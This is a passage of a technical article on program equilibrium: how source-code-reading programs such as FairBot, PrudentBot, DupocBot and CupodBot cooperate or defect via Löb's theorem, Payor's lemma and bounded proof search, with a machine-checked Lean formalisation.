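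With visible programs, player 1 can make the same switch only by submitting a different file. Player 2's program then plays A, and player 1 gets at most 0.60. Reading the code doesn't make either player more confident about which messages arrived. When no confirmation comes, the chance that the first message got lost is still 0.526, but player 1's program plays B anyway. She would overrule it at that point if she could, so the equilibrium depends on her being unable to.

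Player 2's program doesn't need to catch every such switch. Suppose it detects the altered file with probability $c$ and then always plays A, and never mistakes the agreed file for an altered one. Player 1's altered program can't tell whether the other program has detected it. If it has, player 1 still gets 0.60 from state a, but she loses 2 whenever a confirmation arrives and her program plays B. This happens in 81% of state-b cases and costs her $0.4\times0.81\times2=0.648$, leaving her with −0.048. The switch doesn't pay if

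$$(1-c)\times0.924+c\times(-0.048)\;\le\;0.88,$$

which requires $c$ to be at least $0.044/0.972$, or about 4.5%. If her program could find out in time and play A instead, she would still get 0.60 when detected, and the required probability would be three times as high, about 13.6%.

Under the first assumption, the general formula is

$$c^*=\frac{\varepsilon\,[L-(1-\varepsilon)M]}{(1-\varepsilon)^2(L+M)}.$$

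The detection rate needed to deter player 1 from switching doesn't depend on the probability of state b. It is 0.34% when the e-mail loss rate is 0.01 and 12.5% when the loss rate is 0.2. As the e-mail becomes more reliable, player 1 has less to gain from switching, so even very poor inspection deters her. In Rubinstein's result, by contrast, making the e-mail more reliable doesn't help at all.

### Reading the rule but not its inputs

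Player 2's program can read that player 1's program plays B in state b, but it still needs the first message to learn that the state is b. This is why the players get 0.88 and 0.96 instead of 1 each.

Player 1 must choose her file before learning the state. Otherwise she could submit one text in state a and another in state b, and player 2's program would read the state from her choice without any e-mail. Both players would then get 1. She would have no reason to mislead him, because a false signal would give her 0 instead of 1.

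Players often do have reasons to mislead. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, extends the theory of commitment devices to players with private information, called their types. Each player learns her own type and then makes a conditional commitment. Forges proves that payoffs are possible in equilibrium exactly when they meet three conditions. First, some joint rule for turning types into actions must produce the payoffs. Second, each player, knowing her type, must expect at least the payoff that the others could hold her down to. Third, the payoffs must be incentive compatible, meaning that no player would gain by having the rule treat her as a different type.

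*Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* shows that, in games with independent private information and suitable punishments, this kind of commitment in a single play can achieve every equilibrium payoff of the infinitely repeated game, as well as some that repetition can't.

Incentive compatibility can rule out every peaceful agreement. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which two countries dispute a territory and country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Suppose, for illustration, that the territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and it wins a war with probability 0.8 if strong and 0.2 if weak.

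A strong country 2 expects 0.7 from war, so it won't accept a smaller share. A weak one would accept as little as 0.1, but it will claim to be strong if that gets it a larger share. An incentive-compatible peace must therefore give both types the same share, at least 0.7. Country 1 then gets at most 0.3, less than the 0.4 it expects from war, so no agreement that always avoids war satisfies Forges's conditions.

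Inspections may not solve the problem, even though players who can prove their types often end up revealing everything. They do so because others take silence as a sign of weakness, and the stronger types don't want to be mistaken for the weaker ones. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, inspectors who assess country 2's army also discover where it is vulnerable, and country 1 could use this knowledge for a surprise attack. A strong country 2 may then prefer to keep the inspectors out, and the countries go to war.

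DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with a device that discloses private information only to suitable devices. Country 2 admits inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to an agreed division and to no surprise attack. With the numbers above, they could agree that country 2 gets 0.75 if it is strong and 0.15 if it is weak. Both countries then do better than in a war, whether country 2 is strong or weak. The inspection prevents a weak country 2 from getting the larger share by pretending to be strong.

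In general, their devices disclose types to one another and play the agreed actions if all the devices are the agreed ones. If one player submits a different device, the others still disclose their types to each other, because they may need this information to choose the right punishment. They disclose nothing to the deviator, because the punishment may work only if she remains uncertain about their types. With such devices, incentive compatibility is unnecessary, and Forges's other two conditions are enough. The players can reach every efficient outcome that gives each of them at least the payoff to which the others could limit that player. The theorem assumes that disclosures are truthful and that everyone sees the same random signal.

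In the e-mail game, player 1's program would have to disclose the state, and player 2's program would have nothing to disclose. If the disclosure always arrived, both players would get 1. If it were sent by the same unreliable e-mail, it would be no better than the first message, and the players would again get 0.88 and 0.96.

Devices that recognise only the agreed devices have the same weakness as CliqueBot. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also write a program that responds to what the other programs do. Each program has two separate outputs, the action it takes and the players to whom it discloses its type. Their program discloses its type to players who disclose theirs in return and either play the agreed action or join in punishing a deviator. It punishes a player who doesn't disclose.

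To avoid an endless chain of programs consulting each other, the program has a small chance $s$ of cooperating without the full check. A deviator can exploit this, so the result is only an approximate equilibrium. The most anyone can gain by deviating is $(1-s)^{-2}-1$ times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when $s$ is 1%.

Visible code can also reveal too much. If country 2's program contains the location of its weak point, country 1 learns the location by reading the code, before any condition on disclosure takes effect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the strategy's code from the private data and showing only the code. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report back only the resulting actions and permitted disclosures. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box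 would delete its contents.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical and that different players' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept much of this. They note that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and they doubt that separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated.

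## Cooperating when cooperation can be proved

The rule "I cooperate if and only if my opponent does" doesn't determine an action when both players adopt it. FairBot follows a slightly different rule and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent does:

```
FairBot(other program):
    if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot
        cooperate
    otherwise
        defect
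```

Vladimir Slepnev first described the program in unpublished work, and Barasz and colleagues published it in 2014. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express facts about programs because a program's text can be encoded as a number.

Write $\vdash X$ when PA proves $X$. Write $\Box X$ for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a PA proof of $X$. Logicians call $\Box$ the provability operator. Against a program $X$, with $C$ for cooperation, FairBot's rule is

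$$[\text{FairBot}(X)=C]\;\leftrightarrow\;\Box\,[X(\text{FairBot})=C].$$

As Oesterheld points out, this FairBot isn't strictly a program, because no algorithm can tell for every statement whether a proof exists. A real FairBot has to limit the length of the proofs it searches for, and Critch (2016) showed that such programs can still cooperate. The argument is easier to follow without the limit.

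### How two FairBots reach cooperation

Suppose Row and Column each submit a FairBot, perhaps in different programming languages. Let $A$ be the statement that Row's program cooperates and $B$ the statement that Column's does. From the two texts, PA can prove

$$\vdash \Box A\to B,\qquad \vdash \Box B\to A.$$

This reasoning only seems circular. Each program might defect because it can't rule out that the other will, so mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation (*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*, 2026).

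Löb's theorem implies that both programs cooperate. It states that if $\vdash \Box P\to P$, then $\vdash P$, where $\vdash$ denotes provability in PA and $\Box P$ is the PA sentence expressing that $P$ is provable. Let $A$ be the statement that Row's program cooperates, $B$ the statement that Column's program cooperates, and $P$ the statement that both do. Any proof of $P$ yields a proof of $A$, which makes Column's program cooperate, and a proof of $B$, which makes Row's program cooperate. We can formalize this argument in PA, so $\vdash\Box P\to P$. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates.

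Since PA proves only true statements, $\Box P\to P$ holds for every $P$. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove $\Box P\to P$ only when it can also prove $P$.

### The idea behind Löb's theorem

The proof resembles an old puzzle about the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose the sentence is true. Then its "if" clause is also true, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists.

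Arithmetic escapes this puzzle because it can't define truth for its own sentences. It can define provability, however, and the diagonal lemma guarantees a sentence $L$ for which

$$\vdash L\leftrightarrow(\Box L\to P).$$

Suppose we already know that $\vdash\Box P\to P$. The proof then runs as follows, and PA can carry out each step.

1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Checking a proof is a finite calculation, so PA can also prove that $L$ has one. In symbols, $\Box L\to\Box\Box L$.
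2. A proof of $L$ gives a proof of $\Box L\to P$. Together with the proof of $\Box L$ from step 1, it gives a proof of $P$. Therefore $\Box L\to\Box P$.
3. Since $\Box P\to P$, it follows that $\Box L\to P$.
4. But $\Box L\to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so PA has now proved $L$.
5. Since PA has proved $L$, it can prove $\Box L$, and step 3 then gives $P$.

If each FairBot ran the other to see what it does, neither would ever finish. Proofs avoid this regress because a proof can mention another proof without containing it. The statement $\Box P$ claims only that some number encodes a proof of $P$, and PA can reason from that claim in a few lines. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) similarly argues that nested arguments avoid the endless recursion of nested simulations.

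The same argument can't prove mutual defection. PA would have to prove that if there is a proof that both programs defect, then both do. A FairBot defects only when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates. A proof that the opponent defects rules out a proof that it cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Barasz and colleagues trace the difference to FairBot's rule, which requires a proof for cooperation but none for defection. Programs that search for a proof of defection instead can behave very differently.

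### Safe, but too generous

FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is sound, meaning that everything PA proves is true. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, so it never cooperates with a program that defects. With the reference payoffs, a player facing FairBot therefore cannot get 3. The player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and at most 0 otherwise, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

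The added comment that separated two CliqueBots makes no difference here, because PA can prove that a commented FairBot follows the same rule.

However, FairBot scores less than it could against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. PA easily proves that CooperateBot will cooperate with FairBot, so FairBot cooperates and gets 2, although it could have got 3 by defecting.

Barasz and colleagues think that cooperating with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, looks like a virtue only because we picture the other program as a person. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost certainly won't, so it formally counts as a CooperateBot. Cooperating with it in return would mean infecting one's friends. They concede that anyone who cared about viruses as much as about friends would have different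 payoffs and would no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### PrudentBot

To exploit unconditional cooperators, PrudentBot adds a test of how its opponent treats DefectBot, the program that always defects:

```
PrudentBot(other program):
    if PA proves that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot
       and PA+1 proves that the other program defects against DefectBot
        cooperate
    otherwise
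        defect
```

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom even to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA itself can't prove. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it couldn't cooperate even with itself.

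When PrudentBot meets FairBot, PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA can verify that PA+1 proves this, so the DefectBot test is satisfied within PA. PrudentBot then cooperates exactly when PA proves that FairBot does, FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that PrudentBot does, and Löb's theorem applies as before. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. CooperateBot fails the DefectBot test because it cooperates with DefectBot.

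With the reference payoffs, the program on the left gets:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot in every column, but it has to consult a third program. Suppose a program chooses its move using only what PA can prove about how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the program. The program therefore can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and cooperates with both.

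Barasz and colleagues call FairBot and PrudentBot modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler programs. Rice's theorem rules out a method for predicting arbitrary programs, but an algorithm can work out the result of any match between two modal agents. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that does this and used it to check the paper's results.

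PrudentBot does worse than FairBot against at least one opponent. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes a program that cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. This program is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot. It also defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can't prove this without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore defects against the program and both get 0, whereas FairBot would have got 2.

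PA+2, a stronger system that adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, fixes this case because it can prove that the program defects against DefectBot. According to Barasz and colleagues, using a stronger system for the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it exploitable. But they also describe a series of increasingly delayed FairBots and report, omitting the proof, that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot cooperates with at most finitely many of them.

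### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

The sentence $L$ has nothing to do with cooperation, and the proof introduces it only to make Löb's theorem work. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, Critch (2023) avoids it by using a lemma from James Payor:

$$\text{if }\;\vdash\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x,\;\text{ then }\;\vdash x.$$

Let $x$ be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates. In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023), Critch calls the group trustworthy if $\Box x\to x$ holds, that is, if it will cooperate once it has verified that it will. The lemma applies to any group that provably cooperates whenever it can verify that it is trustworthy.

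| Step | What PA proves | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x\to(\Box x\to x)$ | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy | True of any statement |
| 2 | $\Box x\to\Box(\Box x\to x)$ | If it verifiably cooperates, it is verifiably trustworthy | PA can prove step 1 |
| 3 | $\Box(\Box x\to x)\to x$ | If it is verifiably trustworthy, it cooperates | Assumption |
| 4 | $\Box x\to x$ | It is trustworthy | Steps 2 and 3 |
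| 5 | $\Box(\Box x\to x)$ | It is verifiably trustworthy | PA can prove step 4 |
| 6 | $x$ | It cooperates | Steps 3 and 5 |

Critch applies the lemma to three programs, which may use different proof systems as long as each system extends PA. Each program cooperates if it can prove the following: if all three systems prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates. Together these rules give the assumption in step 3, so all three programs cooperate. He counts about six lines of logic in this argument, compared with about 18 in one that begins by proving Löb's theorem.

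In the two-player version, Row's program cooperates if and only if PA proves that Column's program will cooperate given a proof that Row's does. This is $A\leftrightarrow\Box(\Box A\to B)$, where $A$ means that Row's program cooperates and $B$ that Column's does. Payor's motivation, given in the comments on Critch's post, is that when Row finds that Column's decision depends on what he expects her to do, she shouldn't go on to consider what he thinks she thinks. Her own choice determines what he will find, so she can suppose he finds that she cooperates and check whether he then cooperates too.

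*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) measures how much nested reasoning this saves. It supposes that a program defects, works out what the other program must then be considering, and continues inwards until it reaches a contradiction. This takes two levels for Payor's version and four for the original FairBot.

*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* restates FairBot's rule in terms of betrayal. A player betrays its opponent if it defects even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player cooperates if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it. The restated rule is logically equivalent to FairBot's, so it produces the same behaviour.

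If a fair player has a proof that its opponent cooperates, it cooperates too, because an opponent that cooperates can't be betraying anyone. Fair players therefore never betray anyone. A fair player can prove this about another by reading its code, so the two cooperate. This argument is elementary, but showing that this definition of fairness is equivalent to the original one requires Löb's theorem.

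### Which robust programs cooperate with each other

If several kinds of program can recognise cooperation without matching texts, the players might still choose different kinds. Oesterheld examines four and shows that every pair of them cooperates and is in equilibrium. They are FairBot, a version of PrudentBot, and two others:

- CIMCIC, from earlier work by Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.
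- The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

CliqueBot is compatible with none of the four, since it defects against all of them and they defect in return.

FairBot can cooperate with an ε-grounded FairBot even though one program searches for proofs and the other runs code. If FairBot cooperates, so does the ε-grounded program, because it either copies FairBot or cooperates anyway. FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the ε-grounded program cooperates. Such a proof would therefore lead the ε-grounded program to cooperate, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because the implication it looks for follows directly from the ε-grounded program's definition.

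PrudentBot is more difficult because the ε-grounded program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore has PrudentBot require only that its opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least $\theta$. Cooperation then depends on

$$\theta\le 1-\varepsilon.$$

When $\varepsilon=0.1$, a PrudentBot with $\theta=0.9$ cooperates and both players get 2. If $\theta$ is 0.95, PrudentBot defects. The $\varepsilon$-grounded program then cooperates 10% of the time, so PrudentBot averages 0.3 and its opponent averages −0.1. The original PrudentBot requires certainty, so it defects for every $\varepsilon$ above zero.

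Oesterheld finds the results reassuring because programmers who take quite different approaches can still cooperate. But the theorem covers only these four designs. A program can be unexploitable and cooperate with itself but still be incompatible with PrudentBot, as the program that can't be assessed in PA+1 shows.

### Whether a proof can replace common knowledge

Once PA proves that both programs cooperate, it can prove that it proves this, and so on without end. These levels of proof correspond to the levels of common knowledge. FairBot doesn't use the further levels, because it needs only one finite proof to cooperate.

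The players who submit the programs also need less confidence in each other. In the electronic mail game, a player needed to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would play B before risking it herself. Suppose Row thinks that Column will submit FairBot with probability $r$ and DefectBot otherwise. Her expected payoff is $2r$ from submitting FairBot and 0 from submitting DefectBot, so she prefers FairBot whenever $r$ is above zero. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot doesn't require her to guess Column's exact text. Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium, but a player who thinks the other might have submitted FairBot does better by switching to FairBot.

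The programs do need to share some logic. Two FairBots with different proof systems can still cooperate if both systems contain a common core that is strong enough for Löb's theorem and can prove that both systems contain it. The systems can even contradict each other. In an example from Barasz and colleagues, one FairBot uses PA+1 and the other uses PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The two cooperate because both systems contain PA, which is enough for the proof of cooperation.

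Compatibility doesn't make the false axiom safe, however. For example (this one is not from the paper), a program might cooperate only if PA contains a contradiction. PA contains none, so the program defects. But the FairBot with the false axiom can prove that PA contains one, and therefore that the program cooperates, so FairBot cooperates and gets −1. A player who relies on FairBot for protection needs a sound proof system, whatever system the opponent uses.

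Writing $X(\text{FairBot})=C$ also assumes that program $X$ has received FairBot's text. Suppose that pages sometimes arrive blank, as in the earlier example with CliqueBot, and that a program defects when its page is blank. Two CliqueBots still earned $2(1-q)$ each, where $q$ is the chance of a blank page. Two FairBots get 2 each when $q$ is zero but 0 for every $q$ above zero, a drop as sudden as the one in the electronic mail game. This calculation is also not from the literature. The FairBots fail because each looks for a proof that the other cooperates, and no sound system can prove this of a program that defects whenever its page is blank.

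FairBot can avoid the collapse by looking instead for a proof that the other program cooperates whenever it receives FairBot's text. Löb's theorem applies to this weaker statement, and two such programs earn $2(1-q)$, just as CliqueBots do. The equilibrium holds for every $q$ because a program that passes the test must cooperate whenever it receives FairBot's text, so it can't earn more than $2(1-q)$. A program that fails the test earns at most 0.

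Other kinds of doubt are harder to write into the rule. Demski (2025), in *Comparing Payor & Löb*, argues that reasoning based on Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to uncertain beliefs, because the theorem fails if $\Box x$ means "I think $x$ is probably true" instead of "$x$ is provable". A forecaster who gives rain a 1% chance can be certain of the statement "if I think rain is likely, it will rain", because she doesn't think rain is likely. By Löb's theorem, she would then have to believe that it will rain.

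Demski also objects that cooperation can depend on whether a program reasons in PA or PA+1, even when everyone is confident that both are sound. This objection is weaker against FairBot, which tolerates such differences, than against PrudentBot or more general decision procedures. He thinks Payor's lemma is a better candidate for a probabilistic version. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) proposes one, although its author later called the post's framing "somewhat confused".

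Barasz and colleagues consider the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their model, even more so than the impractically long computations the model might require. They don't claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas. If Row displays FairBot but runs DefectBot, Column's FairBot finds a valid proof that the displayed program cooperates, so Column cooperates and gets −1. A stronger proof system wouldn't help, because the proof is correct about the displayed program.

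## When the search for a proof is limited

FairBot can't run on a computer, because its search for a proof has no end. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", makes the same search up to a fixed length:

```
DupocBot(k)(other program):
    if there is a proof of at most k characters
       that the other program cooperates with DupocBot(k)
        cooperate
    otherwise
        defect
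```

The number $k$ is the proof budget, measured in characters rather than lines because even a short proof could contain a line too long for any computer to store. The simplest search goes through every string of up to $k$ characters in alphabetical order and checks whether it is a valid proof. There are finitely many such strings, so DupocBot always stops. Critch analysed the program under the name FairBot$_k$, and Critch and colleagues later renamed it.

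Like FairBot, DupocBot is unexploitable if its proof system is sound, so two DupocBots that cooperate with each other are in equilibrium. Whether they cooperate depends on the budget $k$. If $k$ is too small for any proof, DupocBot defects even against CooperateBot.

Two DupocBots cooperate with each other for every large enough $k$. Most people expect them to defect however large $k$ is, because a finite budget seems too small for an endless chain of proofs about proofs. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the two programs would do, around 95% predicted defection after five minutes of discussion.

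### Löb's theorem with a budget

Write $\Box_n X$ for the statement that $X$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Let $p(k)$ be a statement about the number $k$, such as "two copies of DupocBot($k$) cooperate", and let $f(k)$ be a computable budget that depends on $k$. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem states that if $f$ grows fast enough and

$$\vdash \forall k\;\big(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\big),$$

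then there is a threshold $\hat k$ such that

$$\vdash \forall k>\hat k\;\; p(k).$$

How fast $f$ must grow depends on how long it takes the proof system to verify its own proofs. If a statement has a proof of $n$ characters, let $E(n)$ be a length within which the system can prove that it has one. The growth condition is

$$f(k)\succ E\big(O(\lg k)\big),$$

where $\lg k$ is roughly the number of binary digits in $k$. For practical proof systems, Critch expects $E(n)$ to be at most proportional to $n$. In that case $f(k)$ only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of $\lg k$, which is a weak requirement, since $\lg k$ is only about 40 when $k$ is a trillion. The logarithm appears because a proof about a particular $k$ has to mention $k$, and writing it in binary takes about $\lg k$ characters.

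The proof follows the one for the original theorem but also tracks proof lengths. It uses a second, smaller budget $g(k)$, which grows faster than $\lg k$ but slowly enough that $E(g(k))$ stays well below $f(k)$.

1. A version of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula $\psi$ for which the system proves, for all $k$, that $\psi(k)\leftrightarrow(\Box_{g(k)}\psi(k)\to p(k))$.
2. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters. The system can verify this in about $E(g(k))$ characters. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of $p(k)$, and for large $k$ its total length is below $f(k)$.
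3. By assumption, a proof of $p(k)$ within $f(k)$ characters implies $p(k)$. Therefore $\Box_{g(k)}\psi(k)\to p(k)$, which is equivalent to $\psi(k)$.
4. The system has now proved $\psi(k)$ for all large $k$ at once, in a single proof of fixed length. Applying it to one particular $k$ adds only about $\lg k$ characters, so the result fits within $g(k)$ when $k$ is large. Therefore $\Box_{g(k)}\psi(k)$.
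5. Steps 3 and 4 together give $p(k)$.

The proof in step 4 has a fixed length however large $k$ becomes, and it never lists the levels of "Row's program proves that Column's program proves", so the budget doesn't run out.

For two DupocBots, $f(k)=k$. If a proof of at most $k$ characters shows that they cooperate, both find it and cooperate, so the theorem's premise holds. The bots therefore cooperate whenever $k$ is above the threshold.

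Two programs can cooperate without having the same text or the same budget. Critch proves that if each program provably cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates, then both cooperate once their budgets are large enough. Each program needs some extra budget that grows with the length of the opponent's text, since a proof about a program has to describe it. If $E(n)$ is proportional to $n$, an extra budget slightly above $6\ell^2$ characters is enough for an opponent of length $\ell$, or about six million characters for an opponent of 1,000 characters.

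Critch also uses the match to challenge causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their decisions at the same moment. Column's program can't get 3 by defecting, because DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Yet causal decision theory might seem to favor printing "defect", since neither printout can affect the other.

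### The rule that looks kinder

CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", reverses the two actions:

```
CupodBot(k)(other program):
    if there is a proof of at most k characters
       that the other program defects against CupodBot(k)
        defect
    otherwise
        cooperate
```

CupodBot never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. Other programs can exploit CupodBot, however, when its limit on proof length is too low. With a limit of ten characters, CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds the proof and defects.

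Critch and colleagues show that two copies of CupodBot($k$) defect against each other when $k$ is large, even though CupodBot is more lenient than DupocBot. Let $p(k)$ be the statement that the two copies defect. If $p(k)$ has a proof of at most $k$ characters, both copies find it and defect. This is again the premise of the bounded theorem, so $p(k)$ is true for every large $k$. When two copies of such a program meet, Löb's theorem leads them to take whichever action the program requires a proof for, whether cooperation or defection.

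When $k$ is too small for any proof, two CupodBots cooperate, because neither can find a proof that the other defects. Once $k$ is large enough, both defect, even though their rule hasn't changed.

Critch and colleagues recommend that institutions about to disclose how they work first adopt a rule like DupocBot's, under which a confident prediction of cooperation triggers cooperation. Two companies may currently cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, while both are ready to defect as soon as they can predict it. Disclosure could then lead each to predict that the other will defect, and to defect in response, making both predictions come true.

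It also sketches a document that two institutions with this rule could sign. Their representatives inspect each other's policies, culture and staff, attach the records, and declare that both institutions will cooperate. The declaration comes true because each institution cooperates once it concludes that the other will. It isn't a contract and carries no penalties.

This is still an analogy. The theorem requires reasoners that can represent computable functions, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and describe those derivations and the effort they take. Critch and colleagues expect general reasoners to have these abilities, but a company's staff don't write formal proofs about another company's culture. The effect is also hard to recognise in practice. The paper suggests currency crises as a possible case, but quotes the economist Paul Krugman's warning that avoidable crises are very hard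 to distinguish from ones that reasonable doubts had already made inevitable.

### Exchanging cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot plays CupodBot with large $k$, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Each program is the other with the actions exchanged, so symmetry suggests that they take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would have to be the one that defects. This argument isn't a proof, because exchanging the actions in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof system, where facts about cooperation might have shorter proofs than the matching facts about defection.

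Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle in their preprint by specifying a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. The system adds two constants to Peano arithmetic, $c_C$ for cooperation and $c_D$ for defection, along with an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Exchanging $c_C$ and $c_D$ throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

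Statements about programs normally refer to them by code numbers, and exchanging the constants does not change these numbers. Duclaux and colleagues therefore refer to each program by an expression that contains the constants, so that exchanging the constants turns the name of DupocBot into the name of CupodBot.

If we exchange cooperation and defection in both programs, each program becomes the other, and every proof search succeeds or fails as before. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot is unexploitable, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. Instead, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1. This holds for every $k$, including small ones, but the proof applies only to systems with this symmetry.

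| Programs with the same budget | $k$ too small for any proof | $k$ large |
|---|---|---|
| Two DupocBots | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Two CupodBots | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |

Two further consequences are not in the paper. At every budget, either two CupodBots cooperate with each other or two DupocBots do, but not both, because swapping cooperation and defection turns one match into the other. Also, two CupodBots are never in equilibrium, even at budgets where they cooperate, because either player can switch to DupocBot and get a payoff of 3.

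### A condition that makes itself true

Critch and colleagues also propose DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. They intended it to prevent exploitation. Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a large enough budget, DIMCID defects against every program, so the worked example in which Critch and colleagues have it cooperating with CooperateBot is wrong.

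The mistake concerns the word "implies". In formal logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whenever I don't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore be extended by one step into a proof of the condition under which it defects. By Löb's theorem, DIMCID then defects whatever its opponent does. This also settles an open problem from the earlier paper, since DupocBot and DIMCID must both defect when they meet.

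CIMCIC, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would make its condition true and cause it to cooperate, so no such proof can exist. Someone who writes such a rule probably wants the program to consider what the opponent would do if it cooperated, which an ordinary logical implication doesn't express.

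### A proof checked by machine

Because a published example could contain such an error, Duclaux and colleagues formalised the theory in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements to prove, and language models from Anthropic's Claude family wrote most of the code.

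Because the kernel checks each proof, a proof's validity doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. But the kernel can't check whether the definitions describe the intended programs, so a sceptical reader still has to check the ten listed definitions on which everything else rests.

About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with proofs of reasonable length, which the earlier papers assumed. Earlier researchers expected the length $E(n)$ to be proportional to $n$. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough for the bounded theorem because the argument uses this bound only for proofs much shorter than $k$.

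The formalisation covers all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with its own copy, and determines the outcome of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved problem in logic about how hard it is to prove that a search has failed.

### What it costs to prove that a search failed

When CupodBot meets DupocBot, CupodBot cooperates because its search fails. DupocBot would cooperate too if it could prove this within $k$ characters, but the exchange of actions shows that no proof that short exists, so it defects.

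The proof system can always establish that a particular search fails, because it can go through all the strings of up to $k$ characters and show that none of them is the required proof. But such a case-by-case proof may be vastly longer than $k$. One might hope for a general shortcut that fits within the original budget. Duclaux and colleagues rule this out with an anti-diagonal program, which does the opposite of what it proves about itself:

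```
AntiBot(k)(other program):
    if there is a proof of at most k characters
       that AntiBot(k) defects against AntiBot(k)
        cooperate
    otherwise
        defect
```

If AntiBot found a proof of at most $k$ characters that its copy defects, both would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. A sound system proves no false statements, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is therefore true but has no proof of at most $k$ characters. It follows that some failed searches have no short enough certificate of their failure. If this one had such a certificate, AntiBot would find it and cooperate.

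AntiBot is artificial, but the same problem arises with a program that almost always cooperates. CupodTrollBot($k$) defects if it finds a proof of at most $k$ characters that its opponent's text is exactly that of CupodBot($k$), and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot's text is different, which a person reading the two programs would see at once.

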